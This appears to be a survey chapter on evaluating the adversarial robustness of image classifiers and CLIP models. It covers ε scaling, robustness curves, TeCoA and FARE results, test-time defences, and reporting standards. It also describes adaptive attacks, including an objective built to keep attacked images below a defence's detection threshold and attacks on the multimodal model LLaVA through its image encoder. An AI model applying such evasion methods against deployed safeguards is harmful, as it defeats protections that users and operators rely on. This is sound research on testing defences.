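Suppose the target images have a fraction c of the original contrast, so each value x becomes ½ + c(x − ½). A classifier can restore the contrast by stretching the values, but this also stretches the attacker's change from δ to δ/c. At half contrast, an attack of 8/255 is equivalent to one of 16/255 on the original images. The black-and-white digits in the distance experiment may have remained robust because their contrast was 82% of the original, which made ε = 0.3 equivalent to about 0.37, a change that rounding can still remove.

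Exposure has a similar effect, but only on part of the brightness range. Raising every pixel value to the power 1.4 darkens an image and shrinks the difference between values of 0.10 and 0.12 from 0.020 to 0.012. When Ding and colleagues retrained networks on CIFAR-10 images with different exposures, clean accuracy after standard training hardly changed, but robust accuracy after PGD training varied widely.

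Resizing an image by averaging pixels can reduce the contrast of fine details without reducing the attacker's limit. A line one pixel wide and 0.2 brighter than its background is only 0.1 brighter after averaging with a neighbouring background pixel. But raising every pixel in a block by ε also raises their average by ε. An ε of 8/255, or 0.031, is therefore 16% of the line's contrast before averaging and 31% after.

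Enlarging an image gives the attacker more freedom at the same ε. Ordinary linear interpolation turns any permitted change to the small image into a permitted change to the large one, and the large image also allows many changes that the small one can't represent. For the same model, an attack applied after enlargement is therefore at least as strong as one applied before it, if the search finds the best change in both cases. An evaluator should state the image size at which ε applies.

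The same ε allows a larger ℓ2 change in a higher-resolution image. If every value changes by ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change is ε√d, where d is the number of values in the image. At ε = 8/255, this is 1.7 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 12.2 for a 224 × 224 one.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tests the effect of resolution using the same pictures at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, with separate models for each size. It measures the mean squared change needed to fool a model on 90% of the images. For one adversarially trained model on pictures of vegetable seeds, the required change fell from 4.54 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 pixels to 0.80 × 10⁻⁶ at 400. The typical change per value (the square root of these figures) fell from 0.54 to 0.23 of one step on the 0–255 scale, but the total ℓ2 size rose from 0.24 to 0.62 because the larger image has 39 times as many values.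 So whether higher resolution makes a model easier to attack depends on the measure. The experiments limit the ℓ2 size rather than the largest change, but they suggest that a fixed ℓ∞ limit becomes a harder test as resolution rises.

### Applying ε after normalisation

Most networks receive normalised values z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a colour channel. A change of δ to the pixel becomes δ/σ after this step. If σ is 0.25, a limit of 8/255 on pixels corresponds to 32/255 on normalised values. An evaluator who applies 8/255 to the normalised values by mistake permits a pixel change of only

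0.25 × 8/255 = 2/255

The normalisation error can greatly inflate reported accuracy. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at several values of ε. Its accuracy was 62% at 1/255, 32% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255. An evaluator who made the error would report between 32% and 62% at 8/255, instead of 8%. The error alone probably doesn't explain the implausible PACS results in the early workshop paper by Alhamoud and colleagues, because their later standard model had almost no robust accuracy even at 2/255.

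A related error is to clip normalised values to [0, 1]. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, valid values run from −2 to 2, so clipping destroys most of the image and makes the model look weaker than it is. The evaluator can detect this error by running the attack with ε = 0, which should give the clean accuracy. To catch the first error, the evaluator can convert the attacked images back to the 0–255 scale and check that the largest change is 8.

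Some networks, including Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, normalise each image by its own mean and standard deviation. This restores the contrast of a dull image but magnifies any attack on its pixels by the same factor, so it does not make ε comparable between dull and vivid images.

### A common ε or a scaled one

With a common ε, the attacker can change pixel values by the same amount in every domain. This is useful for estimating how many images a deployed system would still classify correctly in each domain if an attacker could change any pixel value by up to 8/255. Lower accuracy under attack in one domain means the system is more vulnerable to that attacker there, but it doesn't show whether the model transferred poorly or the images were harder to defend.

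The alternative is to scale ε to each domain, for example in proportion to contrast. This can show whether a difference between domains remains when the attack is equally large relative to the images, but not how the system would fare against one attacker with a fixed limit. The result also depends on the chosen scale. An evaluator should fix the scale before seeing any robust accuracy, since a small enough ε makes any domain look safe.

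One possible scale for ε is the distance between classes. If two images from different classes differ by at most D in every pixel value, the image halfway between them is within D/2 of both. Any label a classifier gives this midpoint is wrong for at least one of the two, so no classifier can be robust on both images once ε reaches D/2. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest such D in several datasets, and the last two columns are calculated from their figures.

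| Dataset | Smallest D | D/2 | 8/255 as a share of D/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 23% |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 90% |

On traffic signs, 8/255 is close to the ε at which some pair of images makes perfect robustness impossible. But the smallest distance comes from a single pair, which may be unusual, and the digit experiments of Ding and colleagues show that equal distances don't guarantee equal robustness. The table is therefore more useful for spotting an unreasonable ε than for deciding which ε to use.

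Recent studies choose ε differently. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 on all its datasets except greyscale tissue images, where it lowers ε to 3/255 so that the changes stay imperceptible and don't alter the true label. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) trains its multiclass networks with 8/255 on clothing pictures, 16/255 on Japanese characters and 24/255 on digits, but attacks them with the same range of ε values on all three. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeats part of its analysis at 8/255 and finds the same overall trends as at 4/255, with slightly lower clean accuracy for the robust models.

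### Accuracy curves over ε

Plotting robust accuracy against ε avoids having to choose a single ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) defines this curve in terms of error, and Risse and colleagues used it to show how rankings change. The table shows accuracies under PGD, in percent, converted from their errors for four CIFAR-10 networks.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
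| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Training for provable robustness | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Wide margins with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. In domain adaptation, *TAROT* (2025) reports results on OfficeHome at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Its method leads at all three limits, but the competing methods degrade far more at 16/255, which a test at 4/255 alone would not have shown.

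Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack at ten values of ε on 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models. Under ℓ∞ attacks, every ImageNet model moved by at least two places in the ranking. However, they saw only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves crossed beyond the usual ε, so most of the reordering under this norm probably happens at smaller ε, where clean accuracy still has a large influence. Each test used 1,000 images, so a change of one or two places may also depend on very few images.

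A full curve need not require a separate attack for every ε. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest harmful change dᵢ to each image i, and one run then gives the whole curve:

R(ε) = #{ i : dᵢ > ε } / n

where dᵢ is 0 for an image that the model gets wrong from the start. The search may miss a smaller change, so the curve is still an upper bound. On the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues had kept aside for testing, their strongest set of such attacks gave ℓ∞ accuracies about 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack's at the usual ε. All their attacks use gradients, however, and they warn that the method is unreliable for defences that mask them.

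They also condense each curve into one score, the area under it divided by the area under the best curve their models could jointly produce. This avoids choosing an ε, but models that perform quite differently at small and large ε can get the same score.

For two domains, the curves can also test whether a scaled ε is appropriate. If the target images differ from the source only in having a fraction c of the contrast, and the classifier restores it, then

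R_t(ε) = R_s(ε/c)

The target curve is the source curve compressed towards ε = 0, so rescaling ε by a single factor makes the two coincide. If clean accuracy also differs, an evaluator can compare retention instead of accuracy. If no single factor aligns the curves, no scaled ε makes the two domains equivalent. Black-and-white images are an extreme case. When a classifier rounds every pixel, its retention on these images stays at 100% up to ε = 0.5 and then collapses, whereas its retention on ordinary photographs falls steadily from the start.

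## CLIP models tested on datasets they were not tuned for

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 can only predict its ten classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, receives its list of classes at test time, so an evaluator can test one network on flowers, cars and satellite images without retraining it. Researchers make CLIP robust by adversarially training it on one dataset, usually ImageNet, and then measure clean and robust accuracy on a dozen or more others. Unlike the shifts discussed so far, these tests change the labels as well as the images.

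### Classification by comparison with text

CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text. Its image encoder φ and text encoder ψ each turn their input into a list of numbers, an embedding, and training moved the embeddings of matching images and texts close together. To classify an image x, the evaluator writes a text t_k for every class k, such as "A photo of a dog". CLIP's answer is the class whose text embedding points most nearly in the same direction as the image embedding:

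prediction = argmax_k cos( φ(x), ψ(t_k) )

The cosines serve as the logits. PGD and AutoAttack can therefore attack the image as usual while the texts stay fixed.

The list of classes affects robust accuracy even when the images stay the same. Define the margin of an image with true label y as

m(x) = cos( φ(x), ψ(t_y) ) − max_{k≠y} cos( φ(x), ψ(t_k) )

The prediction is correct if m is positive, and robust if m stays positive under every permitted change. Adding a wrong class to the list can raise the highest wrong-class score but never lower it, so neither clean nor robust accuracy can increase. The prediction for a picture of a beagle may be robust if the only alternative is "truck", but not if the list also contains "basset hound". A score on two classes is therefore hard to compare with a score on 1,000 classes, even when the images are the same.

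Researchers call a test "zero-shot" if nobody tuned the model on that dataset. CLIP's pretraining data may still have included many similar images, so a zero-shot dataset is not necessarily an unseen domain in the way that sketches were for the PACS models.

### TeCoA and FARE

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. It applies ordinary adversarial training to the image encoder, with the cosines as logits:

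min over φ of Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} −log( exp f_y(xᵢ + δᵢ) / Σ_k exp f_k(xᵢ + δᵢ) ), where f_k(x) = cos( φ(x), ψ(t_k) )

The original version used two PGD steps at ε = 1/255 for ten epochs. Mao and colleagues report that it was more robust than CLIP by an average of over 31 points on ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets.

TeCoA's loss uses only the ImageNet class names. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, argue that this can badly distort the embeddings as far as other classes are concerned. Their method, FARE, uses no labels. It trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean one:

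L(x) = max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ_orig(x) ‖₂²

They prove that if an embedding moves by a distance d, its cosine with any text changes by at most 2d/‖φ_orig(x)‖. The difference between two cosines then changes by at most twice that amount, so the predicted label can't change as long as

d < m · ‖φ_orig(x)‖ / 4

where m is the original margin. This holds for any list of classes, which helps explain how FARE can work with labels it never used. It also suggests why similar classes are a problem. With a margin of 0.08, the embedding can safely move by 2% of its length. With a margin of 0.008, perhaps between two similar car models, the safe distance is only 0.2%. The bound doesn't certify the trained network, because PGD only estimates the largest movement and training does not control it on new images.

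Schlarmann and colleagues used 500 ImageNet images to measure the squared distance between each model's embeddings and the original CLIP's embeddings of the clean images. For models trained at 4/255, the mean on clean images was 47.6 for FARE and 292.7 for TeCoA. Under a 100-step attack at 4/255, it was 81.9 for FARE and 335.0 for TeCoA, compared with 903.8 for the original CLIP.

### Accuracy on individual datasets

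For their main comparison, Schlarmann and colleagues tuned a large CLIP network on ImageNet for two epochs with 10-step PGD. They measured clean accuracy on all test images but robust accuracy on only 1,000 images per dataset. They attacked with the first two parts of AutoAttack, APGD-CE and APGD-T, or with APGD-CE alone on datasets with two classes.

The table covers the models trained and attacked at ε = 4/255. Accuracies are in percent, and retention is calculated from them. The original CLIP has 0.0% robust accuracy on every dataset at this ε.

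| Dataset | CLIP clean | TeCoA clean | TeCoA robust | TeCoA retention | FARE clean | FARE robust | FARE retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (used for tuning) | 74.9 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 59% | 70.4 | 33.3 | 47% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 54.2 | 34.2 | 63% | 56.7 | 30.9 | 54% |
| STL-10 (ten common objects) | 99.3 | 93.4 | 74.3 | 80% | 96.0 | 74.4 | 78% |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 93.2 | 76.1 | 55.2 | 73% | 87.1 | 50.7 | 58% |
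| Stanford Cars (models) | 77.9 | 37.9 | 8.4 | 22% | 63.8 | 12.7 | 20% |
| FGVC Aircraft (models) | 31.8 | 11.8 | 2.1 | 18% | 22.0 | 2.6 | 12% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 62.6 | 22.5 | 6.6 | 29% | 18.3 | 11.1 | 61% |
| PCAM (tissue patches) | 52.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 88% | 50.0 | 50.2 | 100% |
| Average of 13 zero-shot datasets | 73.1 | 54.2 | 31.9 | 59% | 61.1 | 32.4 | 53% |

ImageNet-Sketch has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, so only the images change. TeCoA's robust accuracy is 10.1 points lower on sketches than on ImageNet. If we change clean accuracy first in the two-term split, lower clean accuracy accounts for a loss of 12.4 points and higher retention for a gain of 2.3. FARE shows the same pattern. However, the sketches are mostly black and white, and the same ε may be a weaker test on such images.

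On the car and aircraft datasets, an attacker can turn about four-fifths or more of the correct predictions into errors. Small margins between similar class names would explain this, but so might the differences between these images and ImageNet's. An evaluator could separate the two effects by scoring the same car images again with a shorter list of class names.

FARE's lead on cars comes from its clean accuracy, which is 26 points higher than TeCoA's. Under attack, it doesn't keep a larger share of its correct predictions than TeCoA does. On EuroSAT, tuning on ImageNet cut clean accuracy from 62.6% to about 20%, while guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%.

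### How two datasets decide the average

FARE beats TeCoA by 0.5 points in average robust accuracy at 4/255, and PCAM supplies nearly all of this lead. PCAM is a two-class tumour dataset, with patches of lymph node tissue like those in Camelyon17. FARE scores 50.0% on it without an attack and 50.2% under attack, at both 2/255 and 4/255. A model that gives almost every patch the same label would produce these figures. (Robust accuracy can exceed clean accuracy here because the two come from different numbers of images.)

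Excluding PCAM from the average cuts FARE's lead to less than 0.1 points, and excluding EuroSAT as well puts TeCoA ahead by about 0.3 points. The ranking thus depends on whether the average includes these two datasets, on which neither model is very useful.

Sampling error also makes the robustness lead less certain. With 1,000 images from each of 13 datasets, the standard error of an average is about 0.4 points. FARE's 6.9-point advantage in clean accuracy is much better supported because it comes from the full test sets. It is fair to conclude that FARE is more accurate on clean images and about equally robust on average.

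PCAM also distorts the comparison between training limits. Under attacks limited to 4/255, TeCoA trained at 4/255 has an average robust accuracy 4.9 points higher than TeCoA trained at 2/255. PCAM accounts for 2.2 of those points because robust accuracy there rises from 16.0% to 44.0%, which brings the model closer to guessing without making it better at finding tumours.

Robust accuracy on ImageNet poorly predicts average robust accuracy on other datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues also compared three smaller CLIP networks, all trained at ε = 1/255. The results below use the same ε.

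| Model | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust | Zero-shot clean | Zero-shot robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, original network | 54.6 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 38.2 |
| TeCoA, trained again with new settings | 70.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 38.2 |
| FARE | 62.1 | 32.9 | 60.5 | 38.0 |

The new settings added 17.4 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet and none on the other datasets. In OODRobustBench, by contrast, models that gained robustness on source images usually gained some on shifted images too. Three networks are too few to refute that trend, but they show that it may not extend to CLIP and new label sets.

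The table also shows how much a baseline's results depend on who trained it. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses the new TeCoA settings for its comparisons. It also notes that TGA-ZSR, another fine-tuning method, was designed on Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 small pictures in 200 classes) and does worse when the same settings are used on ImageNet. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) instead tunes all its models on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. It reports average robust accuracy about 12 points higher than methods trained on class labels at 2/255, and 6.5 points higher at 4/255. Its own method learns from the captions, so part of the lead may depend on this choice of data.

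### The order of methods under AutoAttack

Several 2026 studies report clean, PGD and AutoAttack accuracy for the same CLIP models. Two of them, *AGFT* (2026) and *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), tune on ImageNet and test on ImageNet and 14 other datasets. The first four rows below come from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) and are averages over 14 datasets. The last three come from *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026).

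| ε | Model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Attack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 35.85 | 33.89 | 1.96 |
| 1/255 | Naive FLYP with score penalty | 53.87 | 35.28 | 33.33 | 1.95 |
| 1/255 | TeCoA | 51.35 | 33.77 | 32.17 | 1.60 |
| 1/255 | Naive FLYP | 51.66 | 32.89 | 31.23 | 1.66 |
| 4/255 | FARE | 48.0 | 46.2 | 45.9 | 0.3 |
| 4/255 | TTC | 40.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 4/255 | Original CLIP | 63.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

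PMG-AFT adds a penalty to TeCoA that keeps the class scores close to those of the original CLIP. Naive FLYP replaces TeCoA's loss with the one from CLIP's pretraining. The four fine-tuned models rank in the same order under both attacks, and PGD overstates each model's accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points relative to AutoAttack. PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA shrinks from 2.1 points under PGD to 1.7 under AutoAttack. Both retain about 62.5% of their clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so the lead comes entirely from PMG-AFT's higher clean accuracy.

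PGD is less reliable when it evaluates the original CLIP at a small ε. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), the original model's accuracy under PGD-100 at ε = 1/255 is 7.85% on average and 33.46% on STL-10. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε is 0.05%. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests of the smaller CLIP, also at 1/255, average accuracy over 13 datasets is 0.3%, so accuracy on STL-10 can be at most about 5%. The networks may differ, but most of the 33% is probably due to PGD failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

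The step size may be one weakness. AGFT evaluates with 20 PGD steps of 1/255. At ε = 1/255, if a run starts from the original image, the first step moves each pixel value to the edge of its permitted range. Later steps can only leave it there or return it to the original value, so the search skips all values in between.

"AutoAttack" doesn't always mean the same attack in these studies. The COCO study uses the name for only APGD-CE and APGD-T. Using just these two is more reliable for evaluating adversarially trained networks than other defences.

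FARE's figures at ε = 4/255 look wrong. The model loses about 2 points in the table, but it lost 29 at the same ε in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests of their own model. One possible explanation is that the attacked images were generated by attacking the original CLIP and then given to FARE.

### Attacks computed without the defence

Researchers commonly compute attacks on the original CLIP when they test defences that leave its weights unchanged and intervene when an image arrives. TTC (test-time counterattack), from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), adds its own small change to the image. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes this change as moving the image away from the embedding that the attack produced. R-TPT instead adjusts the text prompts for each image.

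*Beyond False Stability* (2026) sets out the usual evaluation. PGD attacks CLIP without any defence, and the evaluator then passes the same altered images to each defence. Let g be the defence's processing step, f the classifier and δᵢ⁰ the change that PGD found for f alone. The reported accuracy is

#{ i : f( g(xᵢ + δᵢ⁰) ) = yᵢ } / n

This upper bound on robust accuracy may be a very loose one, because the search never tried to defeat g.

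Schlarmann and colleagues' experiments show how large the difference can be. They attacked LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, and scored its captions by their similarity to human-written ones. LLaVA with the FARE encoder scored 105.3 on images that had been attacked using the original CLIP encoder, and 40.9 when they attacked it directly. Both attacks were at 4/255.

*Beyond False Stability* argues that the usual evaluation is realistic because an attacker may have the public CLIP model without knowing about the defence. This scenario is legitimate, but the measured robustness depends on the defence staying secret, so it can't be compared with the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network tested against an attacker with full knowledge of the network.

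The attack's goal also affects the measured accuracy. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* tests TTC at 4/255 with three goals. PGD left 25.4% accuracy when it pushed images towards a chosen wrong label, 10.2% when it used no labels, and 2.7% when it pushed images away from the text of their true label. AutoAttack reduced these figures to 6.2%, 1.6% and 0.3%. Even if these images were computed without the defence, 0.3% is an upper bound on TTC's robust accuracy at these settings, so a stronger attack could hardly change the conclusion.

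Brahma and Biswas (2026) object to TTC's settings for a different reason. TTC takes more counterattack steps when the evaluator uses a larger ε, and the extra steps lower clean accuracy. A real user doesn't know how strong the next attack will be, so evaluators should measure clean and robust accuracy with the same settings, fixed before the attack.

Raising ε is an easy way to find a broken evaluation. If accuracy hardly changes while ε grows many times larger, the attack has probably failed. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can turn every picture plain grey, so no defence can do better than guessing. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports the kind of collapse a working attack should produce in two older test-time defences. TTE falls to single-digit accuracy at 4/255 and almost to zero at 16/255, and HD reaches zero at 8/255.

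### Attacks on random and optimising defences

An evaluator can run AutoAttack on the whole system instead, but the standard version may still fail. Suppose that g improves the image in several optimization steps. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

∇ₓ L( f(g(x)), y ) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_u L( f(u), y ), with u = g(x)

where J_g describes how the output of g changes with its input. If the program doesn't record the operations inside g, J_g is missing or wrong, and the attack can't anticipate how the defence will respond. *CLIPure* (2025) makes this point about attacks that leave the purification steps out of the gradient computation, and does not count them as genuinely adaptive. When J_g is unavailable, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces it with something simpler. The simplest choice is to act as if g returned its input unchanged.

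Random defences need a further correction. If g also depends on a random number r, each gradient describes only one draw, and an attack may follow noise. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over M draws:

(1/M) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L( f(g(x, rⱼ)), y )

This reduces the noise by a factor of √M but multiplies the computation by M. Randomness also makes the definition of robustness less clear. A system that classifies an attacked image correctly 90% of the time will classify it correctly in all of 20 independent attempts only 12% of the time. Standard AutoAttack can therefore also underestimate robustness, if it records one unlucky draw as a successful attack. An evaluator has to state whether the attacker gets one attempt or many.

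CLIPure removes suspected adversarial changes from the image embedding instead of the pixels. It reports 95.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The AutoAttack accuracy is about 20 points higher than that of the adversarially trained Wang model in OODRobustBench. CLIPure also tests the defence with BPDA and EOT, which is more than many test-time defences do, but a lead this large still needs to be confirmed with an independent adaptive attack.

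### Re-evaluations in 2022 and 2026

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) re-tested nine image-classification defences that optimise at test time, comparing each with its static model, the same classifier without the test-time step. None improved significantly on static defences. Some made the underlying classifier less robust while also needing more computation for each image.

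Comparing a test-time defence with the static model is essential because the defence is often added to an adversarially trained network. If that network alone has 55% robust accuracy and the full system has 56%, the defence has added one point, although a paper could present the result as 56% robustness. The original CLIP has almost no robust accuracy as a static model, so nearly all of the reported figure depends on the defence and on whether the attack took it into account.

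Test-time defenses can slow inference considerably. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports 3.4 milliseconds per image for plain CLIP and 176 for R-TPT. The paper's own method takes 4.2 milliseconds on clean images and 26.2 on attacked ones, which suggests that it runs most of its computation only when an image appears to have been attacked.

Some CLIP defences decide whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction using a measurement that should differ between clean and attacked images. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) re-tested six recent defences of this kind and found their reported robustness "substantially overestimated". All six failed under basic adaptive attacks. The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD, targets the measurement without computing full gradients through the defence, and it markedly reduced robustness in tests on 13 datasets.

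A simple version of such an attack shows the problem. Suppose that a defence measures how far an image's embedding drifts when it adds noise, and intervenes only if the drift s exceeds a threshold τ. An attacker can maximise

L( f(x + δ), y ) − λ · max( 0, s(x + δ) − τ )

The first term steers the search towards a wrong label. The second, with weight λ, penalises any change that would trigger the defence. If the search finds an image that gets a wrong label with s below τ, the defence does not correct it. PGD on plain CLIP does not search for such images, so an evaluation that uses only PGD can make the measurement seem more reliable than it is. *Beyond False Stability* also uses drift under noise to decide when to intervene, and its attacks do not account for the defence.

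## What a robustness report should contain

Readers of the PACS study can't tell why accuracy was sometimes higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, because Alhamoud and colleagues don't say how many images each attack covered. Many open questions about published robustness figures come from similar omissions. Answering them rarely takes more computation, because most of the information exists once the attacks finish and the evaluator only has to keep it.

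### One row for each model and domain

The table below is a template, filled in for the PGD-trained model that Alhamoud and colleagues tested on PACS at ε = 2/255. Accuracies are in percent, with standard deviations over training seeds after the ±. Question marks stand for values missing from the paper.

| Model | Test domain | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Retention | Images attacked | Same images for both attacks | Seeds |
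|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Source domains, average | 92.83 ± 0.22 | 78.12 ± 0.37 | 76.00 ± 0.33 | 82% ± ? | ? | ? | 4 |
| PGD training | Photographs, unseen | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 4 |
| PGD training | Art, unseen | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 4 |
| PGD training | Cartoons, unseen | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 4 |
| PGD training | Sketches, unseen | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 4 |
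| PGD training | Unseen domains, average | 75.29 ± 0.56 | 55.82 ± 1.74 | 56.69 ± 0.91 | 75% ± ? | ? | ? | 4 |

The four middle rows are empty, even though the last row averages their results. Retention here is the published mean AutoAttack accuracy divided by the published mean clean accuracy. Its spread can't be calculated from the other columns, because clean and robust accuracy may be correlated across seeds. An evaluator should calculate retention for each seed and domain, then average the results.

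If both attacks ran on the same images, the AutoAttack column isn't the best estimate of robust accuracy. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend scoring each image by the worst result under any attack:

R = #{ i : the model classifies image i correctly under every attack } / n

On unseen PACS domains this would give at most 55.82%, the lower of the two columns.

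The most useful supplement is a file with one line per image, recording its name, its domain and whether the model classified it correctly without an attack, under PGD and under AutoAttack. For 10,000 images and four seeds, the 120,000 yes-or-no outcomes fit in 15 kilobytes. Readers can use this file to calculate the attack gap and to compare the model with a later one on the same images.

### Facts to state beside the table

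A short methods note should give:

- the norm and ε in pixel units, before normalisation, and the image size at which the limit applies;
- the loss, steps, step size and restarts for PGD, and the code version, the component attacks and the number of target classes for AutoAttack;
- the number of classes in the test set and the number of labels from which the model may choose;
- all resizing, cropping and normalisation, and whether each step comes before or after the attack;
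- the rule for choosing test images, with the list of file names or the random seed;
- the result for each domain as well as the average, and the weights in that average;
- the rule for choosing the checkpoint and the hyperparameters.

The number of classes can change between domains even when the task seems to stay the same. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each contain only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and CIFAR10-R has no aeroplanes or horses. The test is harder for a model that can predict any of the 1,000 labels than for one restricted to the 200 that occur.

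Test sets also differ in size. Li and colleagues attacked at most 10,000 images from each CIFAR-10 variant and 5,000 from each ImageNet variant, but CIFAR10.1 has only 2,000 images. At a robust accuracy of 40%, the standard error is 1.1 points with 2,000 images and 0.5 with 10,000, so a difference that is clear on the larger set may be noise on the smaller one.

Carlini and colleagues also ask for a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. They assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They want researchers to release their code and the exact network they evaluated. They mention one re-evaluation in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

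### Choosing the checkpoint and hyperparameters

Training usually produces many candidate networks, one for each combination of settings and each saved epoch. Choosing the one with the highest accuracy on the target domain gives an optimistic result, partly because the winner was probably lucky. Suppose ten candidates all have a true robust accuracy of 56%, and the evaluator attacks each on its own sample of 1,000 images. The standard error is 1.6 points, and the highest of ten normally distributed results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner would score about 58.4%. If all ten are tested on the same images and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the winner's score would still be about 1.1 points too high on average.

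More test images would remove sampling luck, but choosing a training run by its accuracy in the test domain would still give a misleading result. In the unseen hospital, the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD-trained networks had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between training runs, so the best of ten runs would score about 7 points above the average. That network may really be better there, but a hospital without labelled images of its own couldn't have identified it.

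*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced DomainBed, describes three rules for selecting a model. Training-domain validation holds back some images from every source domain and picks the model that does best on them. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all but one source domain, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each source domain. It then retrains on all the source domains with the best settings. The third rule, called "oracle", uses images from the target domain. It considers only the final checkpoint of each run, which limits the advantage because the evaluator can't also pick the best epoch.

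Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the kind of shift that the model will face, but on PACS, with three source domains, it needs three training runs for every combination of settings and one more at the end. Training-domain validation takes less compute, but it tests a model only on familiar kinds of image.

None of the three rules specifies whether the validation images should be clean or attacked. Alhamoud and colleagues followed the first rule, and their formula for the validation loss uses clean images. Using clean images may have selected networks that were past their most robust epoch. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit of 128/255, stopping early cut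 the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%.

That 2.7-point gain came from the choice of epoch alone. With an earlier checkpoint, the original PGD training performed as well as the best methods of the time. If only the new method is stopped early, a comparison can therefore credit it with a gain that early stopping would also have given the old method.

The best epoch also depends on the amount of training data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-10 networks for 400 epochs. Without generated images, the most robust checkpoints came at epochs 86 and 88. With 20 million generated images, the best checkpoint came at the end, early stopping hardly mattered, and training for too few epochs left the network underfitted. The same fixed stopping epoch would therefore not suit both cases.

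A sensible default is to select every method's checkpoint by robust accuracy on held-out source images, or on a held-out source domain if resources allow. The selection attack can be short, but it shouldn't be the one used in training. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network can overfit to its training attack, for instance by masking its gradients, and selecting with the same attack would favour the checkpoints that overfit most. Oracle results are still useful in a separate column because they show how much a better selection rule could gain.

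### A paired test for two models

Suppose that two networks, X and Y, face AutoAttack on the same 1,000 images from an unseen domain.

| | Y correct under attack | Y wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|
| X correct under attack | 520 | 60 |
| X wrong under attack | 35 | 385 |

X has a robust accuracy of 58.0% and Y has 55.5%. The 905 images on which they agree don't help to rank them. Of the other 95, the discordant images, X classifies 60 correctly under attack and Y classifies 35. If the two networks were equally robust, each discordant image would be equally likely to be one that X gets right or one that Y gets right. The exact form of McNemar's test gives a 1.4% probability of a split at least this uneven under that assumption.

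The paired formula given earlier for the attack gap also applies to the difference between two models. Here the difference is 2.5 points with a standard error of 0.97, so the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 4.4 points. If the models had been tested on separate samples of 1,000 images, the same accuracies would have given an interval of −1.8 to 6.8 points, which includes zero and so would not have distinguished the two models.

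Under AutoAttack, the Wang network classifies ten more of the 10,000 images correctly than the Sehwag network does. That lead would be significant at the 5% level only if the two disagreed on no more than 20 images, for example if the Wang network were right on 15 and the Sehwag network on the other 5. Two networks with different training methods almost certainly disagree on far more.

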